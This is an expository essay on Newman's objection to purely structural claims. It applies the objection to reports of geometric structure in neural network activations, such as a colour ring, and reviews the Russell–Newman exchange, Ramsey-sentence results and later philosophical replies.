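# Newman's Objection and Purely Structural Claims about Neural Network Representations

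## What is a structural claim about a neural network?

Newman's objection is an argument in the philosophy of science against describing a thing only by its abstract structure. The mathematician Max Newman published it in 1928. Structure here means the pattern of relations among things, whatever the things and relations are. Newman argued that someone who knows only the structure of a part of the world knows almost nothing about it except how many things it contains. Philosophers have mostly discussed the argument in connection with what scientific theories can teach us about things nobody can observe.

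Newman's objection also applies to claims about neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Its numerical settings, called weights, come from training on examples, not from a programmer. Researchers often report finding structures inside these networks, such as a colour wheel, a timeline or a map. The objection threatens any such report that doesn't specify which relations inside the network make up the structure.

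### Activation vectors and the six colours

A layer of a network consists of units, or neurons, and for each input every unit produces one number, its activation. The list of these numbers is the layer's activation vector. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) explains that each unit can be treated as an axis of a space, so that a layer of *n* units gives a space of *n* dimensions and each activation vector is a point in it. A layer of two units gives a plane, and the activations 0.3 and 1.2 are the coordinates of a point on it. Real layers are much wider. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) studied six models whose spaces have between 2,048 and 3,584 dimensions. Distances and angles are as well defined in such a space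 as they are on a plane, even though nobody can picture it. The distances, angles and shapes that a set of activation vectors forms are its activation geometry.

Suppose a researcher gives a language model the same sentence six times, changing only the colour word: red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple. She records one layer's activation vector each time, which gives her six points. She then says that the network "contains the colour ring", the circle of hues in which red is next to orange, orange is next to yellow, and so on to purple, which is next to red. What has she claimed?

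### Relations, isomorphisms and structure

*Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism* (Frigg and Votsis, 2011) gives the standard definitions needed to answer this question. It treats a relation as the set of all ordered groups of objects to which the relation applies. If the only objects are Philip and Alexander, "is the father of" is the set whose single member is the pair (Philip, Alexander). This set leaves out what it means to be a father. Similarly, "is next to on the colour ring" is a set of pairs: red–orange, orange–yellow, yellow–green, green–blue, blue–purple and purple–red, each in both orders.

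Any set of pairs counts as a relation in this sense, even one chosen by rolling dice. Two different descriptions can also pick out the same set, as "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" do in an example that Frigg and Votsis take from the philosopher W. V. Quine.

Take a set of objects together with some relations on it, and call the whole a system. An isomorphism between two systems is a one-to-one matching of their objects under which a relation holds in the one exactly where the corresponding relation holds in the other. Six people at a round table, with the relation "sits beside", are isomorphic to the six colours: match the first seat to red, the second to orange and so on, and people sit beside each other exactly when their colours are neighbours. Structure is what all isomorphic systems have in common. Frigg and Votsis mention three people of different heights, three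 books of different prices and three suitcases of different weights. Under "taller than", "more expensive than" and "heavier than" these have one structure, a ranking with three places. (Frigg and Votsis apply the word "structure" to the uninterpreted system itself, which is a difference of bookkeeping only.)

An automorphism is an isomorphism of a system with itself. Moving every colour one step round the ring, so that red goes to orange, orange to yellow and so on until purple goes to red, is an automorphism because neighbours remain neighbours. The ring of six has twelve automorphisms: six rotations, including the trivial one that moves nothing, and six reflections. So someone who knew the ring's entire structure could not tell from that alone which place belongs to red. The ranking of three has only the trivial automorphism, because any other rearrangement puts a shorter person above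 a taller one.

### Three readings of "contains the colour ring"

The researcher's sentence can express any of three claims.

(a) Some relation or other on the six activation vectors forms a ring.

(b) Some map of a permitted kind carries the six vectors onto a ring.

(c) One named relation, such as cosine similarity, forms a ring on the six vectors, and in hue order.

Reading (a) is a purely structural claim, and it is hard to see how it could be false. If we list the six vectors in any order and pair each with the next and the last with the first, the pairs make up a relation that forms a ring. Sixty such rings exist for any six objects, including six vectors from an untrained network, so the claim holds whether or not the network has learned anything about colour. Newman proved the general version of this result.

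Reading (b) depends on which maps are permitted, where a map is a rule that sends each activation vector to a new point. If every map is permitted, (b) reduces to (a), because the six vectors can be sent anywhere. Researchers therefore restrict the maps, most often to linear ones, which can rotate, stretch or flatten a space but cannot bend it. A probe, a small model trained to read a chosen property off activation vectors, is usually a linear map. It isn't obvious in advance how much a restriction rules out. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) start from the hypothesis that the values of a feature and their representations stand in a continuous one-to-one correspondence. For a full circle of hues, this requires the representations to form a closed loop. For a feature with a finite number *m* of separate values,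 they note, it requires only *m* separate points, so six colour words need only have six separate representations.

Reading (c) specifies the relation as cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. We can make the claim precise by requiring that the two vectors most similar to each colour's vector belong to its neighbours on the hue circle. For red, these must be orange and purple, and the claim is false if they are green and blue. The researcher has added both a specific relation and a record of which vector came from which word. Without that record, a ring ordered red, green, orange, blue, yellow, purple would also satisfy the claim, because it has the same structure as the hue circle.

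Modell and colleagues make a similar distinction when they add a second hypothesis, that cosine similarity falls as the distance between two feature values grows, at least for nearby values. They gave sentences with English colour names to an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns each text into a vector of 3,072 numbers, and reduced the vectors to three dimensions. The colours lay roughly around a loop in the order of the hue circle. It was much less clear whether distances along the loop matched distances on the circle. They call the match only "weakly plausible" for colours, though it was good for dates of the year.

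So, in practice, one of (b) and (c) can be true without the other. An older experiment illustrates this. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared three language models with CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which distance approximates the difference that people see. One test fitted a linear map from the models' representations of colour terms to CIELAB coordinates, and scored it by how much more of the variation it explained than a map fitted to shuffled colours. Another ranked the pairs among 18 colour terms by similarity inside the model (Pearson correlation, which is closely related to cosine similarity) and by similarity in CIELAB, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. When the model BERT received the colour words on their own, the linear map scored 0.73 on average across layers, and the agreement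 between rankings averaged 0.01. With the words inside simple sentences, the agreement reached 0.24 in the best layer, compared with 0.76 for the map. The two scores are on different scales, so the gap between them is not meaningful by itself. But a working map and an average agreement of almost zero are what we would expect if the colour information could be extracted from the representations but was not reflected in their plain similarities.

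Loyola and colleagues found something comparable in newer models. They measured how well the models' similarities agreed with CIELAB, on a scale with a maximum of 1. For everyday and figurative colour descriptions, agreement stayed between 0 and about 0.2, was highest in the early layers, and fell by about 80% towards the output. Yet a linear probe on the sixth layer of one of these models, Mistral-7B, distinguished warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy, although that distinction is much coarser than a ring. A paper could report either number under the heading "the model represents colour", and a reader who did not ask which relation or which map was meant would draw opposite conclusions from the two. The dispute about Newman's objection and activation geometry depends on this difference between (a), (b) and (c).

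### Why claim only structure?

Researchers may describe relations between activations, and leave those relations unnamed, because individual coordinates mean very little. If two neurons in one layer of a simple network are swapped, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, the network computes the same function, but two entries in each of that layer's activation vectors are exchanged. Training starts from random weights, so there is no reason to expect a given neuron to do the same thing in two networks trained on the same data with different random seeds. On the related question of meaning, *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) argues that the available evidence does not warrant a general belief that single units, layers or weights stand for individual aspects of what the network is about.

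Patterns of relations seem to be more stable. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) collects findings on this: networks trained from different seeds have different coordinates, but researchers can align their subspaces, and individual features only partly match one to one. Even the word spaces of different languages line up under an orthogonal map, which is a rotation with or without a reflection. *On the Internal Representations of Graph Metanetworks* (2025) reports pairwise comparisons of ten networks of each type, trained from different starting weights. The comparisons used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores the agreement between two tables of pairwise similarities. Ordinary networks scored between 0.9 and 1 at every layer. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes hue as a closed one-dimensional curve inside models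 that process both images and text, and reports strongly correlated similarity tables across the three models tested.

Relations usually recur across training runs, but there are exceptions. In the same seed comparison, graph metanetworks, which take other networks as their input, had clearly different internal representations from one run to the next. In the addition tasks of *Context Staircase* (2026), changing only the random seed produced visibly different geometries, because each run settled on its own dominant frequency. A method that relies on relations recurring therefore has to assume that they do. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) explicitly states as its core assumption that retraining a network changes the coordinates of its vectors but preserves the angles between them.

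In all these cases, the recurring relation is also one that somebody named beforehand, either an angle or a particular similarity score. This is evidence for claims like (c), but it doesn't justify dropping the name and claiming (a) instead.

*Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025), one of the most ambitious relational results, also fixes its relation in advance. It ignores the order of a classifier's output neurons and tries to recover which neuron stands for which class. It compares the table of inner products between the neurons (a measure of how far two vectors point the same way) with the table from a reference network, under every possible reordering. For networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, the best fit identified every class correctly. The paper attributes this to "relational structure alone", but that structure was defined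 by the inner product, which was chosen at the start. The method also works only when the similarities are uneven enough to leave a single best fit. Because of its automorphisms, a perfectly regular ring of six would fit its reference equally well in twelve ways, and the matching could not tell red's neuron from green's.

Philosophers call a general form of this attitude structural realism, the view that what successful science gets right about the unobservable world is its structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) credits the view's modern revival to John Worrall, who observed in 1989 that physicists had replaced the solid ether with the electromagnetic field as the carrier of light but kept the form of the theory. Epistemic structural realists hold that we can know only the structure of the unobservable world, while ontic structural realists hold that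 structure is fundamentally all that exists.

In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) tried to find out whether machine-learning researchers hold such a view by sorting five influential papers according to three criteria of Culcu's own. The criteria were whether a paper treats neurons and features as things in their own right or as mere nodes, whether it treats structure as discovered or imposed, and, if discovered, whether it treats structure as an empirical pattern or a mathematical object. Culcu classified three papers as structural idealism, the view that structures are human constructs that serve to organise and predict. The other two were classified as eliminative structuralism (only structures exist) and non-eliminative structuralism (objects exist, but their place in a structure defines them), which left none under structural realism.

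That zero is weak evidence, because Culcu did all the coding alone and chose the papers partly for being readable without specialist knowledge. They include an essay on the meaning of interpretability and a survey of explainable reinforcement learning, but no study of activation geometry. *Against All Likelihood* (2026), which appeared later, is a counterexample. It links its position to structural realism by name and argues that learning should aim at the relations, laws and mechanisms that bind the world together, not at objects or states. But that thesis is about structure in the world, and a researcher could accept it without believing anything in particular about six activation vectors.

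## What did Newman prove, and against whom?

Newman aimed his objection at the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who published *The Analysis of Matter* in 1927. Grattan-Guinness (2012), in *Logic, Topology and Physics*, records that Newman heard Russell give parts of the book as lectures in Cambridge in 1926 and helped him prepare two chapters for publication. Newman worked in topology, the study of the properties of shapes that survive continuous stretching and bending. He read his criticism to a Cambridge philosophy club in December 1927 and published it in April 1928.

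### Why Russell thought we know only structure

Russell wanted to say what physics tells us about the world beyond our experience. He started from percepts, his word for the events that make up someone's experience, such as seeing a red patch or hearing a note. He rejected phenomenalism, the view that percepts are all there is, and Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, explains Russell's main reason. When several people look at a table from different sides, their percepts differ in an orderly way, roughly as the laws of perspective predict for views from positions around a centre. Russell didn't believe this was an accident. He assumed that the percepts belong to a larger group of events around the same centre, most of which nobody perceives.

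Newman compares this to a large white screen on which red marks appear wherever someone treats a small patch. If the marks fit a set of concentric circles, we would infer that the circles continue across the parts we can't treat.

According to Russell's causal theory of perception, percepts have causes, and many of these causes are events that nobody perceives. To learn about these events, Russell relied on the principle that different effects have different causes. If someone hears two notes at once, two physically different stimuli have reached the ear. If the notes can be ranked by pitch, the stimuli can also be ranked by some characteristic that corresponds to pitch, though we cannot learn from the principle what that characteristic is. Russell concluded that we can infer the structure of the physical world from our percepts, but nothing about its qualities. Newman compared this knowledge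 of unperceived events to what one could tell a blind man about a picture.

In *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, Demopoulos and Friedman suggest a further motive. They find Russell's explicit case against phenomenalism inconclusive and think the new physics of the 1920s may have influenced him more. Relativity and quantum theory seemed to describe the world more abstractly than common sense or classical physics did, so it was natural to think that physics conveys only mathematical form.

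Newman thought the thesis had attractions. For instance, it makes sense of the question whether matter consists of atoms. One can describe the London Underground by drawing a plan of each station and then a map that shows every station as a single dot. Newman proposed that a system "consists of atoms" if it divides into groups in this way. That property is purely structural, but Newman insisted that evidence must settle whether matter has it. Demopoulos and Friedman treat this as the standard Russell's theory has to meet, namely that we discover the structure of the world rather than stipulate it.

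### The proof

Newman argued that Russell's theory fails this standard. If we know only structure, then all we know about the physical world is that there is some relation *R* under which the things in it have the structure *W*. We know what *W* is, but about *R* we know only that it exists. Newman's objection was that any collection of things has the structure *W* under some relation, if it contains the right number of things.

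The proof is short. Let *W* be the structure of a set *U* with a binary relation *R* on its members, and let *A* be any other set with as many members as *U*.

1. Because the two sets have equally many members, there is a one-to-one matching *f* that gives each member of *U* its own partner in *A* and leaves no member of *A* over. Choose any such matching.
2. Define a relation *S* on *A* by copying *R* through the matching: *S* = {(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) : (*x*, *y*) is in *R*}.
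3. By this definition, *x* and *y* stand in the relation *R* exactly when their partners *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*) stand in the relation *S*. So *f* is an isomorphism, and *A* has the structure *W* under *S*.

The proof uses no information about the members of *A* except how many there are. Step 2 is legitimate because any set of pairs counts as a relation by Russell's own definition. *Is Structure Not Enough?* (Votsis 2003) proves a more general version, which covers several relations at once and relations among three or more things. It also allows *A* to be larger than *U*, in which case the structure occupies only part of *A*. If *A* is smaller than *U*, no one-to-one matching exists, so the structure won't fit. So "some relation on part of *A* has the structure *W*" is true exactly when *A* has at least as many members as *W* requires.

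When the sets are infinite, the proof needs strong assumptions from set theory. Demopoulos and Friedman point out that in the 1920s it was unclear whether these assumptions belonged to logic, to mathematics or to neither, and someone who rejected them could still treat the structural claim as empirical. This reply fails when there are finitely many objects, because we can write the relation down without them.

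### Sixty rings on six colours

We can number the places of the ring from 1 to 6 and match them arbitrarily with the six activation vectors from the colour example: 1 with yellow, 2 with purple, 3 with red, 4 with blue, 5 with orange and 6 with green. Copying the ring through this matching gives the pairs yellow–purple, purple–red, red–blue, blue–orange, orange–green and green–yellow. These pairs also form a ring, although it has nothing to do with hue.

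There are 6! = 720 ways to match six places with six vectors, but the ring's twelve automorphisms change the matching without changing the pairs. Each ring therefore arises from twelve matchings, which gives a total of 720/12 = 60 rings. We can check this by fixing red and arranging the other five colours around the circle in 5! = 120 ways. This counts every ring twice, once clockwise and once anticlockwise, so the total is 120/2 = 60.

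All sixty rings exist on the six vectors at once, and only one puts the colours in hue order. Demopoulos and Friedman stress that Newman's problem remains even after we have settled which objects we are talking about. If we specify these six vectors, from this layer of this network, all sixty rings still exist.

### Real relations and important relations

An obvious response is that most of these relations are artificial and shouldn't count. Newman considered several ways for Russell to say so.

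Naming the relation would not save Russell's claim that we know only structure. Newman took him to have in mind "causal continuity", which holds between events that directly adjoin one another in a causal chain. If we know only structure, that name can only mean "whichever relation has the structure *W*", which adds nothing to the structural claim. If we know anything more about causal continuity, we know something that isn't structural.

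Alternatively, Russell could require the relation to be real and not fictitious. Newman defined a fictitious relation as one whose only property is that it holds between the things it holds between. A bare list of pairs is an example. But the requirement is too easy to meet. Newman took four events named *a*, *α*, *β* and *γ*, and a fictitious relation that links *a* to each of the others. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" links the same events, and it is not a bare list. The same method works for our arbitrary ring. If six people sit around a table and we match them, in seating order, with the yellow, purple, red, blue, orange and green vectors, then "matched with people who sit side by side" is a real relation between vectors, and it forms exactly that ring. Demopoulos and Friedman show that wherever there is a fictitious relation with a given structure, there is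 also a real one with that structure.

The people at the table have no bearing on how the network works, so the defender will want to reply that the relation is trivial and only important relations count. Russell had used the word "important" similarly when he discussed geometry. Many sets of objects satisfy the axioms of geometry, including sets of numbers, and he called the physical interpretation the important one. Newman accepted this, because we can tell the physical interpretation from the others by its connection with our percepts. But if all we know about several relations on a set of unperceived events is which events each one holds between, we have no basis for judging which relations are important. Importance would have to be a basic, unanalysable feature of the world, which Newman called absurd. Some later philosophers have accepted something close to it, under names such as "natural"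 or "founded" relations. Either way, anyone who calls some relations real or important is making a claim about them that goes beyond structure.

Newman added that even if we had a satisfactory way to mark off a class of important relations, we would still need evidence that some structures are not produced by any relation in the class. If there are no such structures, the restriction excludes nothing. Similarly, a researcher who permits only certain maps from activation vectors to a ring has to show that those maps could have failed to produce a ring.

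Newman concluded that Russell must admit direct knowledge of at least one relation between unperceived events, which he called "causal proximity". Two events stand in this relation if they happen near each other in space and time, or overlap. Russell could then say that we know the structure of the physical world under causal proximity. That would be an important claim, but Newman thought it would be harder to defend. We learn what proximity is from our own percepts, and we would have to extend the concept to the insides of atoms. Russell would also need a reason to allow direct knowledge of this non-structural feature but not of others.

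### Russell's reply

In a letter to Newman on 24 April 1928, Russell admitted that his claim that we know only the structure of the physical world was "either false or trivial", and said he was somewhat ashamed not to have noticed this. He said he had not really meant to make the claim, and had always assumed that the physical world is continuous in space and time with the world of percepts. In particular, he had assumed that a percept and an unperceived event can be "co-punctual" (roughly, overlap in a common region of space-time), and he believed that we can perceive this relation when it holds among percepts. He had not yet worked out how far this would answer Newman's objection.

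This reply uses the remedy Newman had proposed, a definite relation that we know from experience. But in his answer of 29 May (Grattan-Guinness transcribes the whole exchange), Newman doubted whether causal proximity between unperceived events had a clear enough meaning. Demopoulos and Friedman object instead that Russell's earlier theory didn't allow direct acquaintance with a relation between percepts and physical events, and that he now allowed it because he needed it, without changing his account of acquaintance.

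Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that most readers have misunderstood the letter because a "not" is missing from it. In a bracketed aside, Russell says that a claim about the number of things in the world is not quite so trivial as it seems "if, as is not improbable, the cardinal number involved is finite". Landini thinks Russell meant "not finite". His argument depends on well-orderings, which are arrangements in a row such that every non-empty group of members has a first member. The number of objects determines the structure of a well-ordering if that number is finite, but not if it is infinite. For example, the whole numbers can be arranged as 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, or as 1, 2, 3 and so on with 0 after all the rest, and these differ in structure because only the second has a last member. Russell's construction of points in space-time assumed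 infinitely many events that can be well-ordered. Landini concludes that Russell thought he had already avoided Newman's problem.

The textual evidence is against this. Landini concedes that the typed original shows no sign of a missing "not", and that Russell corrected the typescript before signing it. Landini suggests that the sentence can have the negative meaning without the word. But it also makes sense as written, since it would be a substantial discovery that the world contains only finitely many things. More importantly, Russell would face the same problem if there were infinitely many things. Both arrangements of the whole numbers exist on the same set. So it is true that some relation puts these things in the first arrangement, and also true that some relation puts them in the second, but we learn nothing from either claim except how many things there are.

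Landini's argument from the rest of the letter is better. He reads Russell as relying on a known correlation between percepts and their causes, in which different percepts have different causes but different causes can produce the same percept. This is knowledge about the physical world, but Landini thinks it is not knowledge of what the unperceived events are like, so Russell could accept it and remain a structural realist. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* similarly argues that Newman had only exposed an ambiguity, because it was already part of Russell's theory that we perceive some relations. Votsis, by contrast, says that Russell abandoned the pure form of structural realism.

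Russell never published a reply, but Grattan-Guinness notes that Russell made Newman's point in *Human Knowledge* (1948) without mentioning him. Russell wrote there that the relation that orders space-time must not be purely logical. If we define it in terms taken from experience, a statement about the geometry of space-time has substantial empirical content; otherwise it has none. On any of these interpretations, Russell's considered view includes at least one relation that experience specifies. The scholars disagree about whether such a view still counts as "structural realism".

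### The Ramsey sentence

Newman's paper went almost unnoticed until 1985, when Demopoulos and Friedman applied it to a more recent way of stating structural realism, based on an idea that the philosopher Frank Ramsey put forward in 1929. A scientific theory can be written as one long sentence, Θ(*O*, *T*), where *O* stands for observational terms, such as "red" or "pointer", and *T* for theoretical terms, such as "electron". The theory's Ramsey sentence keeps the observational terms but replaces each theoretical term with a variable for a property or relation, giving "there is an *X* such that Θ(*O*, *X*)". Many structural realists hold that this sentence expresses everything we can learn from the theory.

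Ketland gives an example in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II*. "Max Born is the grandfather of Olivia Newton-John" is a specific claim about how two people are related. If we replace "grandfather" with an unspecified relation, we get "there is a relation that Max Born bears to Olivia Newton-John", which is true of any two people.

Demopoulos and Friedman argued that the Ramsey sentence of a whole theory is nearly as weak. If a theory is consistent and all its observational consequences are true, its Ramsey sentence is also true, provided the world contains the right number of things. Newman's construction guarantees that the relations the sentence requires exist. The Ramsey sentences of two theories with the same observational consequences can therefore differ in truth value only if they require different numbers of things. Russell wanted us to learn something about unperceived events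 from physics, but on this account we learn only how many there are. Demopoulos and Friedman therefore say that his realism collapses into phenomenalism.

Ketland corrected their statement of the result in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification* (2004), proving that a Ramsey sentence is true exactly when the theory has a full model that is empirically correct and has the right number of unobservable objects. A model is a set of objects, with relations on them, that makes everything in the theory true. It is "full" if "some relation" in the theory ranges over every possible set of pairs, triples and so on. It is empirically correct if its observable part is isomorphic to the observable part of the real world.

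The proof goes in two directions. Suppose first that the Ramsey sentence is true. Then there are relations on the world's unobservable objects that make the theory true, and the world together with those relations is itself a model of the required kind. Now suppose such a model exists. Its observable part matches the world's, and it has as many unobservable objects as the world, so we can pair the unobservable objects one to one. We then use this pairing to copy the model's theoretical relations to the world, as in step 2 of Newman's proof. The copied relations make the theory true of the world, so the Ramsey sentence is true.

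Requiring a theory to have an empirically correct model is stronger than requiring all its observational consequences to be true. *Does the Truth of a Ramsey Sentence Reduce to its Observational Consequences?* (2013) makes this point against Demopoulos and Friedman. An endless row of lamps, each a finite number of steps from the first, illustrates the difference. According to one theory, an unobservable source powers the first lamp, and whenever it powers a lamp it also powers the next, but there is some lamp it does not power. No source could behave like this, so the theory's Ramsey sentence is false. Yet the theory is consistent, and it implies nothing false about the lamps and their order in sentences that don't mention sets of lamps. Such sentences cannot rule out extra lamps that are not a finite number of steps from the first, and the theory would be true of a row that had them.

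Ketland's result also depends on how the language is divided. He sorts objects into observable and unobservable ones, so he must split ordinary relations too. My thumb is part of my hand, blood cells are part of my thumb, and molecules are part of blood cells. Ketland treats these as three different relations because the first is between observable things, the second between unobservable and observable things, and the third between unobservable things. He admits that this is artificial. The theorem further assumes that relations between observable and unobservable objects are among those replaced by "some relation". Russell's co-punctuality between percepts and unperceived events is one such relation. If a theory names this relation instead of replacing it, the theorem does not apply, and the theory may imply much more about the unobservable world than how many objects it contains.

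Even where the theorem applies, a Ramsey sentence can say more than how many things there are. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) lists the idea that Newman reduced every Ramsey sentence to a claim about number as a common confusion. That reduction holds only if we replace all the terms, including the observational ones. If we keep those, the Ramsey sentence also says that the theory fits what we can observe. Whether this makes structural realism a form of anti-realism is disputed. *Ramsey sentences, structural realism and trivial realization* argues that the best version of structural realism does not accept the premises needed to collapse it into anti-realism.

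We can apply the theorem to neural networks by treating inputs and outputs as the observable part. Suppose a researcher says that a network carries out a certain algorithm, and means only that some internal relations or other, including those that link inputs to internal states, fit the algorithm's steps. Her claim is true if the algorithm gives the same outputs as the network and the network has the right number of internal states. The claim has some content, since the algorithm could have given the wrong outputs. But she could have confirmed it by watching the network's behaviour and counting its states, without learning anything about what happens inside.

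### Is structural knowledge trivial?

So far we have taken Russell's thesis to be that some relation or other has the structure *W*. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, points out a second reading. On the first reading, we replace every non-logical term in a theory with "some", which leaves a claim about number. On the second, our knowledge picks out a structure up to isomorphism, meaning that we know how the relations between the objects are arranged but not which object is which. Lutz holds that this knowledge is far from trivial, and that on this reading Newman's objection merely restates structural realism.

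The example of the six vectors shows how much the second reading adds. Six objects form fifteen pairs, and a two-way relation such as "is next to" either holds or fails for each pair, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 such relations. They fall into 156 different structures. Someone who knows that a particular relation forms a ring has excluded 155 of these, even if she has lost her record of which vector came from which word, though she can't say which of the sixty possible rings it is. But this knowledge is about a particular relation, and something has to settle which relation that is. Newman did not object to claims of this kind. He wrote that the only important statements about structure concern the structure that "a given, definite, relation" sets up. His objection therefore applies only to people who cannot say which relation they mean.

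Votsis defends structural realism more directly. He grants that it would be uninformative to say only that there is a relation with a certain structure, but he denies that a claim is uninformative just because we could derive it without looking at the world. For example, we can derive 133 + 123 = 256 by arithmetic, but we can also count all the objects in a pile of 133 and a pile of 123 and find that there are 256. Votsis argues that the result is still information about those objects, and that a mistake in the counting could have serious consequences. Likewise, set theory guarantees that every structure of the right size exists, but we need empirical work to find out which structure the observable relations have. We then infer that the corresponding unobservable relations share it.

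The comparison is imperfect because arithmetic allows only one total for the two piles, so someone who says 255 is wrong, whereas set theory guarantees a relation for every structure of the right size. If our observations had led us to a different structure, *V*, of the same size, we would have been right to say that some relation among the unobservable things has the structure *V*, but the claim about *W* would have been true as well. The empirical work makes a difference only if the conclusion is about the particular relation that corresponds to the one we observed. Votsis does include this, since he says that one of the many systems with the structure represents the physical system we are studying. His reply therefore succeeds for claims that are tied to a definite system in this way, but it doesn't answer Newman's point about purely structural claims.

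Votsis's second argument is against the demand that we specify the relation at all. He takes from W. V. Quine the view that we can only say what a word refers to by using other words, whose reference is open to the same question. If so, nobody can pick out a physical relation uniquely, and structure is the most that anyone can hope to know. Votsis accepts that unintended interpretations remain, but thinks realists can live with them. This may be reasonable for electrons, but it is a weak excuse for leaving relations between activation vectors unspecified. Russell had no access to unperceived events except through their effects on him, whereas a researcher has the vectors themselves and can calculate the cosine similarity of any two of them. Quine's doubt would apply to the phrase "cosine similarity" only in the sense in which it applies to every other phrase, including "ring" and "six vectors",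 so it gives her no reason to leave the relation out of her claim.

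## What replies have philosophers given, and what does each cost?

Philosophers who accept Newman's proof but still defend structural realism usually add something to the claim that some relation or other has a given structure. They could escape the objection by accepting everything a theory implies about electrons or genes, but structural realists are reluctant to do this because earlier successful theories were wrong about what exists. Augustin Fresnel's theory of light correctly predicted a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a small disc, but it explained light as a disturbance in the ether, which does not exist. According to the pessimistic induction, many successful theories turned out to be false, so we should expect the same of ours. According to the no-miracles argument, however, a theory's success in predicting new phenomena would be a miracle if the theory were not at least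 roughly true. Worrall wanted structural realism to respect both arguments, since physicists kept Fresnel's equations after they abandoned the ether.

Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, derives two conditions from this history. The structural realist must not add the sort of claim that later theories tend to overturn. She must also be able to justify what she adds without using the theory's own account of the unobservable world, because she declined to accept that account.

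### Only some relations count

Rudolf Carnap faced the problem in *The Logical Structure of the World*, published the same year as Newman's paper. He wanted to describe the objects of science purely by their structure, but he saw that arbitrary lists of pairs could satisfy his descriptions just as well as the relations he had in mind. So he allowed only "founded" relations, those that correspond to natural relations we can experience. He also suggested that foundedness might be a basic concept of logic, which would have kept his descriptions purely structural.

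Bueno and Meier (2019), in *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection*, reject this last step. Carnap counted foundedness as a concept of logic because it is very general, but "object" is also very general and is arguably not a concept of logic. Logic also holds whatever the world is like, so a logical concept could not rule out any empirical situation. They treat foundedness as an empirical matter instead, so that a founded relation is one we can experience, directly or through instruments.

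How much this helps depends on what counts as experience. If it covers only what we can see with the naked eye, claims about founded relations have content, but only about the observable world. If it also covers whatever instruments can detect, the claims can describe things we can't see unaided. But then we have to know which relations the instruments detect, and we usually learn this from the theory.

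Bueno and Meier illustrate their proposal with the mechanics of collisions. The theory describes a set of particles, two instants (before and after), a function *v* that gives each particle's velocity at each instant, and a function *m* that gives its mass. Bueno and Meier emphasise that the theory specifies its objects as particles, but that alone would not be enough to answer Newman. The law of collisions is that total momentum (mass times velocity, summed over all the particles) is the same before and after. If *v* could be any function of the right type, it could assign zero to every particle at both instants, and the law would hold for any particles whatever. The law has content only if *v* is velocity and *m* is mass. Their answer to Newman therefore depends on their second requirement, that the relations be specified too.

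The philosopher David Lewis proposed a restriction that does not mention experience. In a 1983 paper, he accepted that every class of things, however miscellaneous, corresponds to a property. But he held that only a small minority of properties are natural, and that sharing these makes things resemble one another. Mass and electric charge are plausible examples, whereas "is a teaspoon or lies north of Paris" is not. On this view, a property can be natural even if nobody has experienced or described it.

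A year later Lewis used this idea against an argument Hilary Putnam published in 1980. Putnam's argument resembles Newman's, but it concerns the words we use and not just relations we leave unnamed. An ideal theory is consistent, agrees with every possible observation and meets every other standard we have for a good theory. Realists think such a theory could still be false. Putnam replied that a consistent theory has a model, and that we can choose a model that fits the observations and has as many objects as the world. We then copy the model's relations onto the world, as in Newman's proof, and let each word of the theory refer to the copy of whatever it stands for in the model. Under this interpretation the theory is true.

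The realist will object that this is not what the words mean, and may add that "electron" refers to whatever has the right causal connection with our use of the word. Putnam answered that any constraint the realist states is "just more theory". The causal claim adds a sentence to the theory, and we can reinterpret "causal connection" along with the other words so that this sentence also comes out true.

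Lewis thought that this confused a constraint with a statement of it. His constraint was that a correct interpretation must, as far as possible, assign natural properties and relations to our words. An interpretation meets this constraint only if the properties it assigns are natural. Giving the word "natural" a new meaning could make the sentence "our words refer to natural properties" true, but it wouldn't make the assigned properties natural.

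Lewis's answer shows how an ideal theory could be false if some properties really are more natural than others. But it gives no independent reason to believe that they are, and Newman had dismissed a very similar idea about importance as absurd. Zahar (2004) argues instead, in *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, that Putnam's theses support structural realism. On his view, our conjectures about the unobservable only mark out classes of models, at most one of which could be the real world. This doesn't explain how one of the models could be the right one.

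Naturalness also raises a problem of evidence. Stathis Psillos argues, in a passage that Smithson quotes, that someone who begins with a structure cannot tell which relations have it or whether they are natural. Dewar (2016), in *Ramsey equivalence*, answers with an example from mathematics. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third. Someone who knows only a group's structure still knows that the triples consisting of two members and their combination have a special status. So knowing a structure includes knowing that some sets are privileged.

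Dewar's answer shows that a structural realist can consistently believe in natural relations. But a physicist needs evidence that the relations behind her theory are natural, whereas a mathematician can stipulate which triples belong to the rule. Smithson considers one possible source of such evidence. Lewis later linked natural properties with basic causal powers, so if physics discovers such powers, it discovers natural properties. Jonathan Schaffer, however, denies that we have reason to think it discovers them.

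Melia and Saatsi (2006), in *Ramseyfication and theoretical content*, examine several ways of restricting the relations and reject them all. As Smithson reports, they observe that people once took being green or being hot to be natural properties, but these turned out to be disjunctive, meaning that a thing can have them by being in any one of several conditions. Being an electron may turn out to be disjunctive too. If the properties behind a structural realist's theory proved disjunctive, she could be wrong even if she claimed only that some natural properties have the structure she describes, without saying which ones.

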